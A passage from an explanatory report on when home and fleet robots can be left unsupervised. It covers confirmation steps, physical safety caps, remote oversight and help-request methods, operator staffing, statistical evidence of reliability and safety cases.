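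Before an irreversible step, the robot should ask for confirmation. It has to name the consequence, as in "Throw away the letter from the bank?", because people soon stop reading generic requests to continue. If nobody answers, the robot should leave the object where it is. Some steps cannot wait, such as turning off a burner under a smoking pan, so the manufacturer has to permit those in advance.

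The robot should also check for danger again immediately before each irreversible step, because a model that checks only at the start will miss a child who walks in later. In LBJ-Bench, 88% of the refusals on safety grounds came before the arm had moved. On the real robot that Sun and colleagues used, only 12 of 214 such refusals came in the middle of a task.

Caps limit the damage when the robot's judgement fails anyway:

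- **Heat.** The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, in *Avoiding Tap Water Scalds*, warns that water at 60 °C can cause third-degree burns in six seconds, while at 49 °C it takes about five minutes. A mixing valve that limits the temperature therefore protects the person in the bath even if the robot misunderstands "toasty".
- **Liquid.** A tap that delivers 10 litres a minute puts up to 300 litres on the floor if the robot freezes and nobody notices for half an hour. A valve that closes after 5 litres limits the flood to a bucketful.
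- **Load.** One rule in ASIMOV-2.0 allows a robot 10 kilograms per arm and forbids it to lift anything over 20. Models often misjudge such limits from pictures, but a robot can raise an object by a centimetre and measure its weight through the joints before carrying it anywhere.
- **Attempts.** A limit on retries should apply to the object rather than to the command. Otherwise the robot can start again from zero whenever someone repeats the instruction or the software restarts, and go on pulling at the same jammed drawer.

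These caps work best outside the model, in a valve, a timer or a simple controller that the model cannot change, like the stove watchdog described earlier. Caps on quantity offer little protection against substances that are dangerous in small amounts. A few pills can poison a toddler, so medicine and strong cleaners should be kept behind a lock that the robot cannot open.

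## Human oversight from a distance

When a robot cannot finish a task, or needs confirmation before it throws something away, it has to contact a person, who may be in another building. In remote assistance, a person answers the robot's questions or takes control of it over a network. A robot that receives this help still counts as unsupervised. What the helper can prevent depends mostly on how much time is left to act.

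### What a remote person can do in time

| Form of oversight | When the person acts | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | Before the robot moves | Bleach placed beside the salad | A cup slipping from the gripper |
| Answering a question | While the robot waits | Heating the wrong bowl | Harm that grows during the wait, such as a pan overheating |
| Taking over the controls | Several seconds or more after an alarm | Further pulling at a jammed drawer | A spill that has already begun |
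| Stopping the robot | A second or more after the danger becomes visible | A slow drift towards a vase | An impact within a fraction of a second |
| Reviewing recordings | Hours or days later | The same mistake tomorrow | Today's mistake |

Suppose the video arrives 0.2 seconds late, the remote operator takes 1 second to notice the danger and press a button, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the robot. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels about 32 centimetres before it starts to brake. By then, a glass that fell from the table at the start has been on the floor for 0.9 seconds. Force limits and automatic stops therefore have to deal with impacts, even when a person is watching.

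A remote stop is still useful for dangers that build up slowly, and the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that includes one. But the stop command cannot reach the robot if the connection is down, so the robot also needs a watchdog that monitors the connection.

Approving a plan gives a person the most time, but it only helps if the plan shows the danger. "Put the bottle on the table" looks harmless unless the person can see the bottle's label and the baby next to the table. A useful approval request would show a current picture, the objects the robot would move and where it would put them.

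An operator who takes over can also make mistakes, such as misjudging a distance on the screen, and someone might steal the operator's password. The operator's commands should therefore pass through the same force limits and safety filter as the policy's.

### KnowNo, a robot that asks when it is unsure

A robot that asks about everything is hardly more useful than a remote-controlled one, while a robot that never asks will act on bad guesses. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a language model that plans a robot's tasks should ask. Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo then works as follows:

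1. The language model receives a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers its own multiple-choice question. The probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The program keeps every option whose score is at least 1 − q, where q comes from earlier examples with known answers.
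4. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose from those that remain.

With a threshold of 0.2, if the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal one scores 0.35, the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the plastic bowl scores 0.9, the robot goes ahead.

Ren and colleagues set q using conformal prediction, which also sets the thresholds of some failure detectors. They recorded the correct option's score in each of 400 example situations. To reach a success rate of 85%, they chose q so that the correct option would survive step 3 in at least 85% of new situations. This guarantee holds even with a poor language model, but the robot asks more often. With GPT-3.5, the robot would have asked in 86% of the kitchen tasks described below, compared with 67% for the Google model that controlled the real robot.

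In these tasks, a robot on wheels picked up objects in an office kitchen and put them in drawers or bins:

| Method | Tasks with a request for help | Correct plans | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 67% | 87% | 76% |
| Simpler rule based on the model's own probabilities | 81% | 87% | 75% |
| Never asking | 0% | 62% | 51% |

Asking a person for help raised the completion rate by 25 percentage points. In a second test, a robot arm sorted toy food using only partial knowledge of a person's preferences. With KnowNo, it completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. The researchers made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so ordinary requests should lead to fewer questions. Newer language models would probably need less help too.

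The robot's plans were correct 87% of the time, but it completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and it assumes that the description of the scene is complete and that the person answers correctly. If people chose wrongly in 5% of the cases in which the robot asked, the success rate in the kitchen test could fall by up to 3.4 percentage points.

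A more important weakness for safety is that KnowNo has the robot ask for help when the model is unsure, but a model can be confident and wrong. In LBJ-Bench, models that put medicine within a baby's reach rarely mentioned any danger, so a rule based on their uncertainty might never have triggered a question. KnowNo's guarantee also counts every error equally, whether the robot picks the wrong fruit or puts a metal bowl in the microwave. For actions that could cause serious harm, the manufacturer should require the robot to ask, however confident the model is.

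### Requests for help from vision-language-action models

A VLA produces movements rather than a list of written options, so detecting when it needs help requires a different signal. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses π0-FAST, a VLA that generates movements as a sequence of tokens. For each token, *INSIGHT* calculates four measures of the VLA's uncertainty, and a small neural network uses the sequence of measures to decide whether the robot needs help at that step.

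In 160 runs of a real arm in a toy kitchen, the network detected 78% of the steps that researchers had labelled as making no progress, and 80% of its requests for help were justified. A simpler method, which set a conformal threshold on a single measure of uncertainty, detected 82% of those steps and kept missed requests below its chosen limit of 20%. It did so by asking far too often, and only 32% of its requests were justified.

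Labelling every step is slow. When Karli and colleagues trained the network using just labels for which runs had succeeded, it detected only 19% of the steps that needed help. But it interrupted successful runs less often, making about one request for every eight runs instead of seven for every ten.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) describes R2-VLA, a method that sets its threshold by how many whole tasks fail. A small network predicts how far the VLA's next movement will differ from an expert's, and the robot asks for help when the predicted difference exceeds the threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers try many candidates on practice tasks and count the failures. Suppose that at most 20% of tasks may fail, and a candidate leads to 25 failures in 200 tasks. If its true failure rate were 20%, a result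 this low would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so it is good evidence that the candidate is strict enough. The test must be stricter when there are more candidates, because one may pass by luck. Among the thresholds that pass, the method picks the one that makes the robot ask for help least often.

The results in simulation, averaged over four groups of tasks, were:

| VLA | Success without help | Success with help | Decisions handed to the expert |
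|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

When π0-FAST sent requests to the expert equally often but at random moments, it succeeded in 65.5% of tasks, so the timing matters. But the "expert" was another trained policy that answered immediately. A person who had to make half of all decisions would in effect be steering the robot, and more than a quarter of the tasks would still fail. R2-VLA can store and reuse the expert's corrections, which reduced the number of requests over time. Each such update changes the robot's behaviour, so the developers have to retest the threshold on new tasks.

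### When to hand over the controls

Some problems need a person to steer. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot hand over control in a state s if either of two conditions holds:

Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s, a) > β

Novelty is measured by training several policies on different samples of the same demonstrations and comparing the movements they propose. If the movements are very different, the situation is probably unfamiliar. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will finish the task after its next movement. The risk measure catches familiar but difficult moments, such as fitting a ring over a peg. When help was available, the robot completed all 20 simulated tasks with both measures, 18 without the risk measure, and 12 without the novelty measure.

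The user chooses how often the robot may ask for help. For a target of 1%, the program sets each threshold so that only the most novel or risky 1% of past states exceed it. This protects the operator's time, but the target isn't based on how often dangerous moments occur, which could be more than 1% of the time. The robot takes back control only when its proposals resemble the person's movements and the risk is well below the level that triggered the handover. Without this gap between the two risk levels, control might switch back and forth every few seconds.

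Ten people then used the method to supervise three simulated robots while playing a memory game with cards. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average. When the same people watched all three robots constantly, without the card game, and decided when to step in, the robots completed 5.1. With an older method, the robots asked for help 22 times per session instead of 8 and completed 3.0 tasks. Help on request can be better or worse than constant watching, depending on how well the robot chooses when to ask. The study was small, and it counted completed tasks rather than accidents.

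### Which robot to help first

If several robots need help at once, someone or something has to decide which to help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, compared rules for this with 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors. The best rule gave priority to robots that were already stuck, then to those whose policy was most uncertain, then to those most likely to get stuck. In one case it achieved 8.8 times as much per unit of human time as another rule. In a test with four real robot arms and two people helping remotely, its advantage was small.

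This order maximises completed work, since a stuck robot produces nothing, but it is poor for safety. A robot that has stopped with a sock in its gripper can wait an hour, while one that cannot turn off a burner needs help immediately. A safer queue would start with the robot whose situation could cause serious harm soonest. The simulation also used trained programs as supervisors, and assumed that supervisors understand each situation perfectly, switch between robots instantly and have no network delay.

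*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends the earliest request in the queue to the next free operator. A failure detector makes these requests after comparing the policy's internal features with those from successful demonstrations. Its balanced accuracy was nearly 95% on four real tasks, including folding a towel and pouring marbles into a bowl. That is much better than most detectors described earlier, but the researchers reset the robot and the objects to the same positions for each comparison, and a home would vary far more.

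Some failures also require a person on site. If the robot tips over the cup of marbles, ARMADA returns the arm to an earlier position while a person puts the marbles back, so this recovery would not work in an empty house.

### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose 50 robots each ask for help twice an hour, and each request takes 1.5 minutes. The work comes to 50 × 2 × 1.5 = 150 minutes per hour, which would keep 2.5 people busy without a pause. Three operators may seem enough, but requests arrive irregularly, so queues form. If requests arrive at random and vary in length in the way that standard queueing theory assumes, the waits are:

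| Operators | Time spent busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 126 seconds | 59% |
| 4 | 63% | 19 seconds | 19% |
| 5 | 50% | 5 seconds | 6% |
| 6 | 42% | 1 second | 1% |

Keeping waits short therefore requires operators to be idle about half the time. Filling five posts day and night takes 5 × 168/40 = 21 full-time employees, not counting holidays and illness. A company under pressure to cut costs could drop from five operators to three, and every robot would still get an answer, but after a much longer wait.

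Some measured workloads are lower. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from task times in tests with a single robot, that one person helping ten robots would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper notes that such averages do not limit how many robots might ask for help at once. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), one operator looked after three robot stations and spent about 10 seconds per run on resetting and scoring. The robots in both studies could wait without causing harm, and the operator at the three stations was in the same building.

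The calculation also assumes that the robots fail independently. If a network fault disconnects all 50 for ten minutes, and each needs a person to check it before it resumes, five operators need 15 minutes to check them all, at 1.5 minutes each. The last five robots wait 13.5 minutes after the connection returns before an operator checks them, or 23.5 minutes including the outage, and new requests from robots that have resumed would lengthen the queue. With three operators, the last robots would wait 24 minutes after the connection returns. A faulty software update could cause a similar rush of requests.

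Extra staff cannot solve this, because no operator can respond during the outage. Each robot has to remain safe for as long as the outage and the queue might last. If robots that paused in an empty room with nothing in their grippers could resume by themselves, operators would be free to help a robot that stopped beside a lit stove.

### The limits of the person at the screen

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the easy work and leaves people with whatever the designers could not automate. A remote operator therefore gets the hardest cases, with little recent practice at the ordinary ones. Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments suggesting that even a motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour without missing things. Remote operators face the same difficulty when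 a robot is reliable, because little happens that needs their attention.

A remote operator also needs time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) reports that drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a non-emergency request. Those drivers were already at the wheel, while a remote operator may first have to work out whose kitchen is on the screen, what the robot was doing and what is in its gripper. A recording of the last 20 seconds would help, but watching it would delay the takeover by another 20 seconds.

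Network delay makes a robot harder to steer. If the operator sees the result of each command half a second late, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 12.5 centimetres in that time. When Sheridan and Ferrell tested remote manipulation with delays of a second or more in the 1960s, operators learned to make a small movement, then stop and wait to see the result. This method works for opening a drawer but is too slow for catching a rolling bottle. The robot must also limit its own force, because the operator will learn too late that the gripper has touched someone's hand.

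Routine approvals can also become a habit, so asking less often, and only about plans with real consequences, should make each answer more careful.

### Remote operators in homes and warehouses

NEO, a home humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. Mielnik (2026) reported in July, in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, that it was due in American homes at the end of 2026. It would not be fully autonomous at first, and operators would steer it, which raised doubts about privacy. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. NEO's hands have touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, writes that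 the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2025 that 1X planned limits on its operators: they would need the owner's approval to take control, owners could declare parts of the home off limits, and the software could blur people in the video. Off-limits areas can improve both privacy and safety. Blurring protects privacy but can reduce safety, because an operator who sees only a blurred shape may not notice a toddler reaching for the gripper. The robot itself should therefore use the unblurred image to detect people, and that image need not leave the house.

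The owner's approval also does not mean that a guest, a cleaner or a child has agreed to a stranger looking through the robot's cameras. A visible signal on the robot would at least let them know when someone is watching. If approval is necessary, an operator cannot help while the owner is asleep unless the owner has agreed to emergency access in advance.

Remote help has been used longer in warehouses than in homes. In 2022, Hoque and colleagues listed Amazon, Nimble and Plus One among the companies whose robots call on remote operators when the robots are at risk or stuck. Remote help suits a warehouse better than a home because the arm often works behind a fence, a parcel can wait, and a colleague can walk over if the remote operator cannot solve the problem.

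Outsiders find it hard to judge how much a robot does autonomously. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos by robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous, one was partly labelled, and five gave no indication. Token Runner could not check the last, from 1X. None disclosed when a person was steering. A buyer should therefore ask how often operators step in during ordinary work, since a video may show the operator's skill rather than the robot's.

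### Constant monitoring or help on request

The best argument for constant monitoring is that robots do not detect all their own failures. A person who sees bleach next to the salad can step in even if the robot's model and failure detector both miss the hazard. Developers still rely on human intervention when they train policies. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a training method in which a person watches the robot's attempts and takes over when it needs correction, and the policy learns from the corrections. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots learned from their own attempts and from human interventions, and reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks. Both papers show that close human attention can improve a policy, which is a reason to provide it early on.

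Constant monitoring costs more as the fleet grows. Assigning one watcher to each of 50 robots, day and night, would take 210 full-time employees instead of 21. Fewer people are needed if each supervises several robots. In *HELP*, by Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), two people supervised twelve robots. One steered remotely, while the other walked among the robots to watch them, call for takeovers and reset the objects. Success rates on four real tasks reached 80% to 95%. But this requires someone in the room, and one person watching twelve robots will miss some mistakes. In a home, constant monitoring would also mean that a stranger is always watching.

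Help on request costs less and is less intrusive, and in the ThriftyDAgger study it also got more work done. Its weakness is that a robot doesn't ask for help when it fails to detect a failure. In the earlier example of a robot that does 200 tasks a day, the detector missed 0.6 failures a day, or 30 a day across a fleet of 50. Reviewers who watched a random 2% of the fleet's 10,000 daily tasks would see about four of these failures a week. They could not undo the damage, but they would learn which mistakes the robots fail to notice.

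For most household tasks, it seems better for a person to help when the robot asks than to monitor it constantly, provided the robot must ask before dangerous steps and people review its work at random. Constant monitoring makes sense for a new control policy, or for a task in which serious harm builds up slowly enough for a person to stop it.

### Choosing the level of oversight

Operators should first establish how quickly a task could cause harm. If harm could occur before a remote person has time to notice the problem, understand it and act, the task needs automatic protection or someone in the room. If neither is available, the robot should not do the task.

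Whether the robot must ask for approval in advance depends on how severe the possible harm is and whether it can be undone. Shelving a book needs no approval because a misplaced book is easy to move, but shredding a document does because it can't be reversed. The same task may need stricter oversight when people are present, especially children or people who cannot move away by themselves.

| Task | Main concern | Suitable oversight |
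|---|---|---|
| Putting plastic cups away in an empty room | Little can go wrong | Help on request, with random reviews |
| Throwing away old papers | Irreversible, but can wait | Approval of each item |
| Carrying hot soup past a toddler | Severe harm within a second | None from a distance: wait until the child has left |
| Simmering a pot | Fire after minutes | Constant monitoring and an automatic cut-off for the stove |

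Evidence that a robot is reliable can justify less oversight over time, but only for the tasks and conditions it comes from. A thousand successful runs with plastic cups are weak evidence that the robot can handle glasses safely, and a software update may change how it handles both. After an update, the operator should return to closer monitoring until the new version has its own record of reliability.

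A company should measure how long its robots wait for an operator's answer at each hour of the day, and focus on the slowest answers rather than the average. If one request in a hundred takes ten minutes to answer at three in the morning, the robots should not start a task at that hour if it can become dangerous within five minutes.

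## Showing that a robot is reliable enough to leave alone

Before leaving a robot alone, its maker needs to know how often it completes the task and, separately, how often it does something that could cause serious harm. Suppose one robot leaves 300 of 1,000 plates on the table because it cannot grip them, while another puts 998 away and drops two on somebody's foot. The second robot is much less safe, despite its much higher success rate.

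Published tests mostly measure task success. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that benchmarks for general-purpose policies test performance in unfamiliar conditions rather than repeatability, speed or safety.

### How small error rates add up

Rachman and colleagues describe a robot that is 99% reliable and makes 100 mistakes a day. At 99.99% reliability, it would still make one a day. If one mistake in 10,000 could injure someone, the 99% reliable robot would make such a mistake once every 100 days on average, and a fleet of 1,000 would make ten a day.

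Errors also add up within a task. If loading a dishwasher takes 20 steps, each step works 99% of the time, and any failed step spoils the load, the robot succeeds with about 82% of loads (0.99²⁰). For it to succeed with 99% of loads, each step would need to work about 99.95% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently. In practice, one mistake often makes the next more likely. Physical Intelligence explains that a VLA trained only to imitate demonstrations makes small mistakes that can lead it into situations the demonstrations did not cover. But a robot that notices and repairs its mistakes can do better than 82%.

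### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a robot completes n runs without a dangerous failure. If the true chance of such a failure is p per run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The rule of three states that after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A hundred clean runs show only that the rate is below about 3%. The exact formula is better for very small samples, and it gives an upper limit of 22% for the 12 successful humanoid stops described earlier. A single failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

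The rule also applies to hours of operation. Performance level d allows a single safety function at most one dangerous failure per million hours. To show that the failure rate is below that limit, a manufacturer needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot running day and night would take 342 years to accumulate those hours, and 1,000 robots would take 125 days.

The hours also have to be ones in which the robot could have caused the harm in question. Time on the charger doesn't count, and time in an empty warehouse doesn't show whether a robot will spill boiling water on a child.

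A fleet's average accident rate can hide a dangerous home. Suppose one home in 100 has a hazard, such as a glass shelf at elbow height, that leads to an accident every 10,000 hours, and the other 99 have no accidents. The fleet's average is then one accident per million hours, but a robot running nonstop in the dangerous home would have almost one a year.

A software update weakens the evidence because the new version may move differently. If the manufacturer updates 1,000 robots every month and counts only the hours of the current version, it never has more than about 720,000 hours, which is enough at best to show that the rate is below about four per million hours. It would need more than 4,000 robots to reach 3 million hours within a month. The old hours are still useful evidence if engineers can show that the update did not affect the relevant parts, for example because it changed the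 speech recognition but not the policy. That is hard to show for a retrained neural network, since training can alter its behaviour in every task.

An unchanged robot faces new conditions when it moves to a new home. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background. A different worktop height or cupboard layout could therefore matter more than a different wall colour.

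*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 policies in simulation and, in one group of tasks, varied the background, lighting, clutter and objects. The policy that did best in the standard scenes scored 22.0 out of 100 there, but only 1.6 in the varied ones.

### The longest runs so far

Companies have reported several long runs of robots at work. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* describes Figure 03 humanoids that took turns at a conveyor belt in May 2026, orienting packages so that the barcodes faced down. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* covers an 11-month deployment of the previous model at a car plant in South Carolina. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that this deployment involved two robots.

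Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its humanoid Digit had passed a milestone at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Digit moves totes, the plastic boxes that hold goods. Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from two companies that use its π0.6 policy: Ultra, which packs online orders, and Weave, which folds laundry in a San Francisco laundromat. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports 92% autonomy for Weave.

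| Robot and task | Who reported it | Amount of work | Result | What counted against the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03, turning packages | Figure AI's chief executive | 200 hours, 249,560 packages | No failures | Not dropped or misplaced packages |
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal | Figure AI | Over 1,250 hours, over 90,000 parts | Target of no interventions per shift, no total given | A person pausing or resetting the robot |
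| Digit, moving totes | Agility Robotics | Over 100,000 totes | No intervention rate given | Not stated |
| π0.6, packing orders | Ultra | One full shift | 96.4% autonomy | Remote staff stepping in |
| π0.6, folding laundry | Physical Intelligence's co-founder | Not stated | Autonomous 92% of the time | Remote staff helping to get a presentable fold |
| π*0.6, making espresso | Physical Intelligence | 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. | Hours without interruption | Interruptions |

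In every row, the company that built the robot or its software, or a business partner, reported the result. Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, notes that Figure's package run was its own livestream, not an independent audit. Outside checks can matter. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive said that a fleet of its robots was already performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW, but a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March, one robot had been practising outside production hours.

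The 200-hour run is impressive as a test of endurance. If one robot was at the belt at a time and none broke down, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one breakdown per 67 hours. But the robots made mistakes. The roboticist Ayanna Howard saw packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one knocked off the belt, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. A home robot that handled plates this way would knock some onto the floor.

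At BMW, Figure aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles. Over 90,000 parts, or about 30,000 cycles, that target would still allow up to 300 faulty cycles. The robot's forearm failed most often, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model. Even if nothing dangerous happened in the 1,250 hours of operation, that would only show that dangerous failures happen less than about once every 420 hours.

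A percentage of autonomy doesn't show how long a robot can work before it needs someone. If Ultra's 96.4% is a share of time, people helped for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. They might have stepped in once for 17 minutes or a hundred times for ten seconds each, and an unsupervised robot would have to remain safe through each of those moments without them. Weave's 92% corresponds to about 38 minutes in eight hours. Humanoids Watch's *Agility Robotics* found no public figures on Digit's uptime or interventions as of May 2026. The totes Digit moved also don't show that it is safe around people, because it did not work with or near people at that site, as Crowe reported in The Robot Report.

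Xiaomi's humanoids completed an eight-hour shift sorting parts at the company's car factory, and their success rate rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% in July (Maxam, 2026, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*).

Success rates are much lower in independent tests on varied tasks. Besides their simulations, Chen and colleagues ran ten policies on three types of real two-armed robot. No company funded the work or took part in the official evaluation. Each policy attempted 18 tasks, ten times each, and three evaluators scored the recordings without knowing which policy they were watching. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials, while people steering the same robots succeeded every time. None of the policies succeeded at inserting a charger.

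The tasks explain much of the difference from the factory results. Chen and colleagues gave the policies only 100 demonstrations per task and chose tasks that demanded precision, memory or many steps, whereas Figure and Ultra each refined one job. Physical Intelligence's own results fall in between. Its policies succeeded 52% of the time on average on a set of difficult household tasks, with under nine hours of training data for most of them. A buyer should therefore expect a robot's record on one well-practised job to be a poor guide to its performance on the next. None of these success rates measures how often the robot endangered someone.

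### What can replace millions of hours

Simulation can supply test hours quickly. A thousand simulated robots running at ten times normal speed would complete 3 million hours in 12.5 days. But the rule of three would then limit the failure rate only in the simulation, not in a real kitchen. Chen and colleagues warn that simulators do not fully capture contact between objects, sensor noise and errors in the robot's movements. Of the ten policies they tested in both simulation and reality, InternVLA-A1 had the eighth-best success rate in simulation but the second-best on real robots. The real tasks differed from the simulated ones, which may explain part of the change in rank. A simulated home also contains only the hazards that someone has included in it.

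Engineers can also cause faults deliberately, for example by freezing a camera or cutting the network connection. If a camera freezes once in 10,000 hours, a manufacturer would have to wait 3 million hours to see 300 freezes, but it can stage 300 in a few days. If the robot stops safely every time, the chance of a dangerous response is below about 1% per freeze. At one freeze per 10,000 hours, that is less than one dangerous response in a million hours. The method covers only faults that someone has thought of, and the estimate is accurate only if the assumed fault rate is accurate. Real faults can also be less clear-cut than staged ones. A greasy lens, for example, may blur half the picture and leave the rest looking normal.

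In a stress test, engineers look for weaknesses without choosing the fault in advance. In October 2026 Figure's founder said that a Figure 03 had walked on a treadmill for nine days, about 560 kilometres, in a test meant to expose failures. Schock (2026), in *Dauerläufer Figure 03*, concludes that this shows the joints are durable, but not that the robot is fit for everyday use.

Near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not, such as a knife that falls when nobody is near. They are more common than injuries, so the data accumulate faster. If a fleet records 30 near misses in 100,000 hours and one in 100 would normally injure someone, the estimate is three injuries per million hours. This estimate is weak because the one-in-100 rate is often a guess and differs between a dropped knife and a dropped spoon. The count also omits the many mishaps that the robot's failure detectors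 miss.

A useful definition of a near miss includes surprising behaviour that did no damage. In November 2026 the Chinese company AgiBot ran six robots in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that the cleaning robot came across a full bin, left its route and ran out of the shop. The robots completed 1,730 tasks and made 147 coffees, but the cleaning robot's departure is more informative to a safety engineer than those successes.

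In a staged release, the manufacturer starts with a few closely watched robots and adds more only if the record stays clean. BMW's deployment followed this pattern, with practice outside production hours before work on the live line. A home robot's stages might look like this:

| Stage | Hours collected | Rate it can rule out if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 robots for 30 days | 7,200 | More than one in 2,400 hours |
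| 100 robots for 90 days | 216,000 | More than one in 72,000 hours |
| 1,000 robots for 125 days | 3,000,000 | More than one in a million hours |

If the robot's true accident rate is one per 10,000 hours, it has about an even chance of passing the small stage without an accident. The middle stage would then produce about 22 accidents unless the manufacturer stops it after the first. A staged release limits how many people a bad robot can hurt, but it still tests the robot's safety on customers. Early buyers may also be unrepresentative, for instance if few of them have toddlers.

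### Arguing from several kinds of evidence

No single test is sufficient, so a manufacturer has to combine several. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. A safety case consists of a claim, the arguments that support it, and evidence for each argument. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

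A safety case requires more evidence than a demonstration provides. Jungco reports that Figure has shown a humanoid completing a four-minute dishwasher task without help, but one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Koetsier (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration provides no information about the rare, ambiguous situations that determine whether a robot is safe.

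Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its wheeled robot can load the dishwasher in a particular type of home while everyone is asleep, with less than one serious injury or fire per million hours of work. At an hour a night, 1,000 robots would need more than eight years to prove this by hours alone, so the case has to rest mostly on other evidence:

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence | Main gap |
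|---|---|---|---|
| The arm will not injure someone who walks in | The robot stops when a person approaches, and force limits apply if it fails to detect them | Tests of the stop, measured collisions | No tests of the force limits on children |
| It will not handle anything sharp or hot | It touches only permitted items, and the owner puts knives away | Trials with knives hidden among the dishes | A knife under a plate |
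| A fault will leave it in a safe state | Brakes hold the arm, the gripper keeps its hold and the base stays upright | Hundreds of deliberate faults | Faults that nobody thought of |
| **Weakest step:** a mishap will leave nothing dangerous behind | The robot detects a breakage and warns the household | Trials with broken plates | Breakages it does not detect |
| The evidence still applies | The software is unchanged and the kitchen is similar | Version records, supervised nights after every change | Unusual kitchens |

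The fourth claim is the weakest because it depends on a failure detector when nobody will look at the floor for hours. Suppose the robot loads 30 items a night, breaks one in 5,000 and misses 10% of the breakages, which would be a good result for a current detector. In 10,000 homes, people would walk into a kitchen with unreported shards about 2,200 times a year. If one in 100 of these led to a serious injury, the rate would be six per million hours of work, six times the claimed limit.

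The manufacturer could have a remote reviewer check pictures of the floor before the household wakes up, since shards harm nobody until someone comes in. But small shards may not show up in a picture. It would be safer to restrict the robot to plastic and steel tableware at night and leave the plates for the morning, which removes most of the danger without relying on the detector.

People who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that supports them. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. Someone outside the manufacturer should therefore try to refute the robot's safety case, for example by hiding a knife under a plate in a kitchen the robot has never seen.

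## Standards and law for robots in factories

Standards contain most of the requirements that a factory robot has to meet. A standard is a document in which an organisation sets out agreed requirements for a product or process. Committees of experts from manufacturers, insurers, research institutes and public bodies usually write standards, and following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

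European Union law sets the goals for machine safety, and standards supply much of the detail. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), lists essential health and safety requirements, for example that a machine must not start unexpectedly. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. If a product follows a standard that the EU has listed for this purpose in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show compliance in another way.

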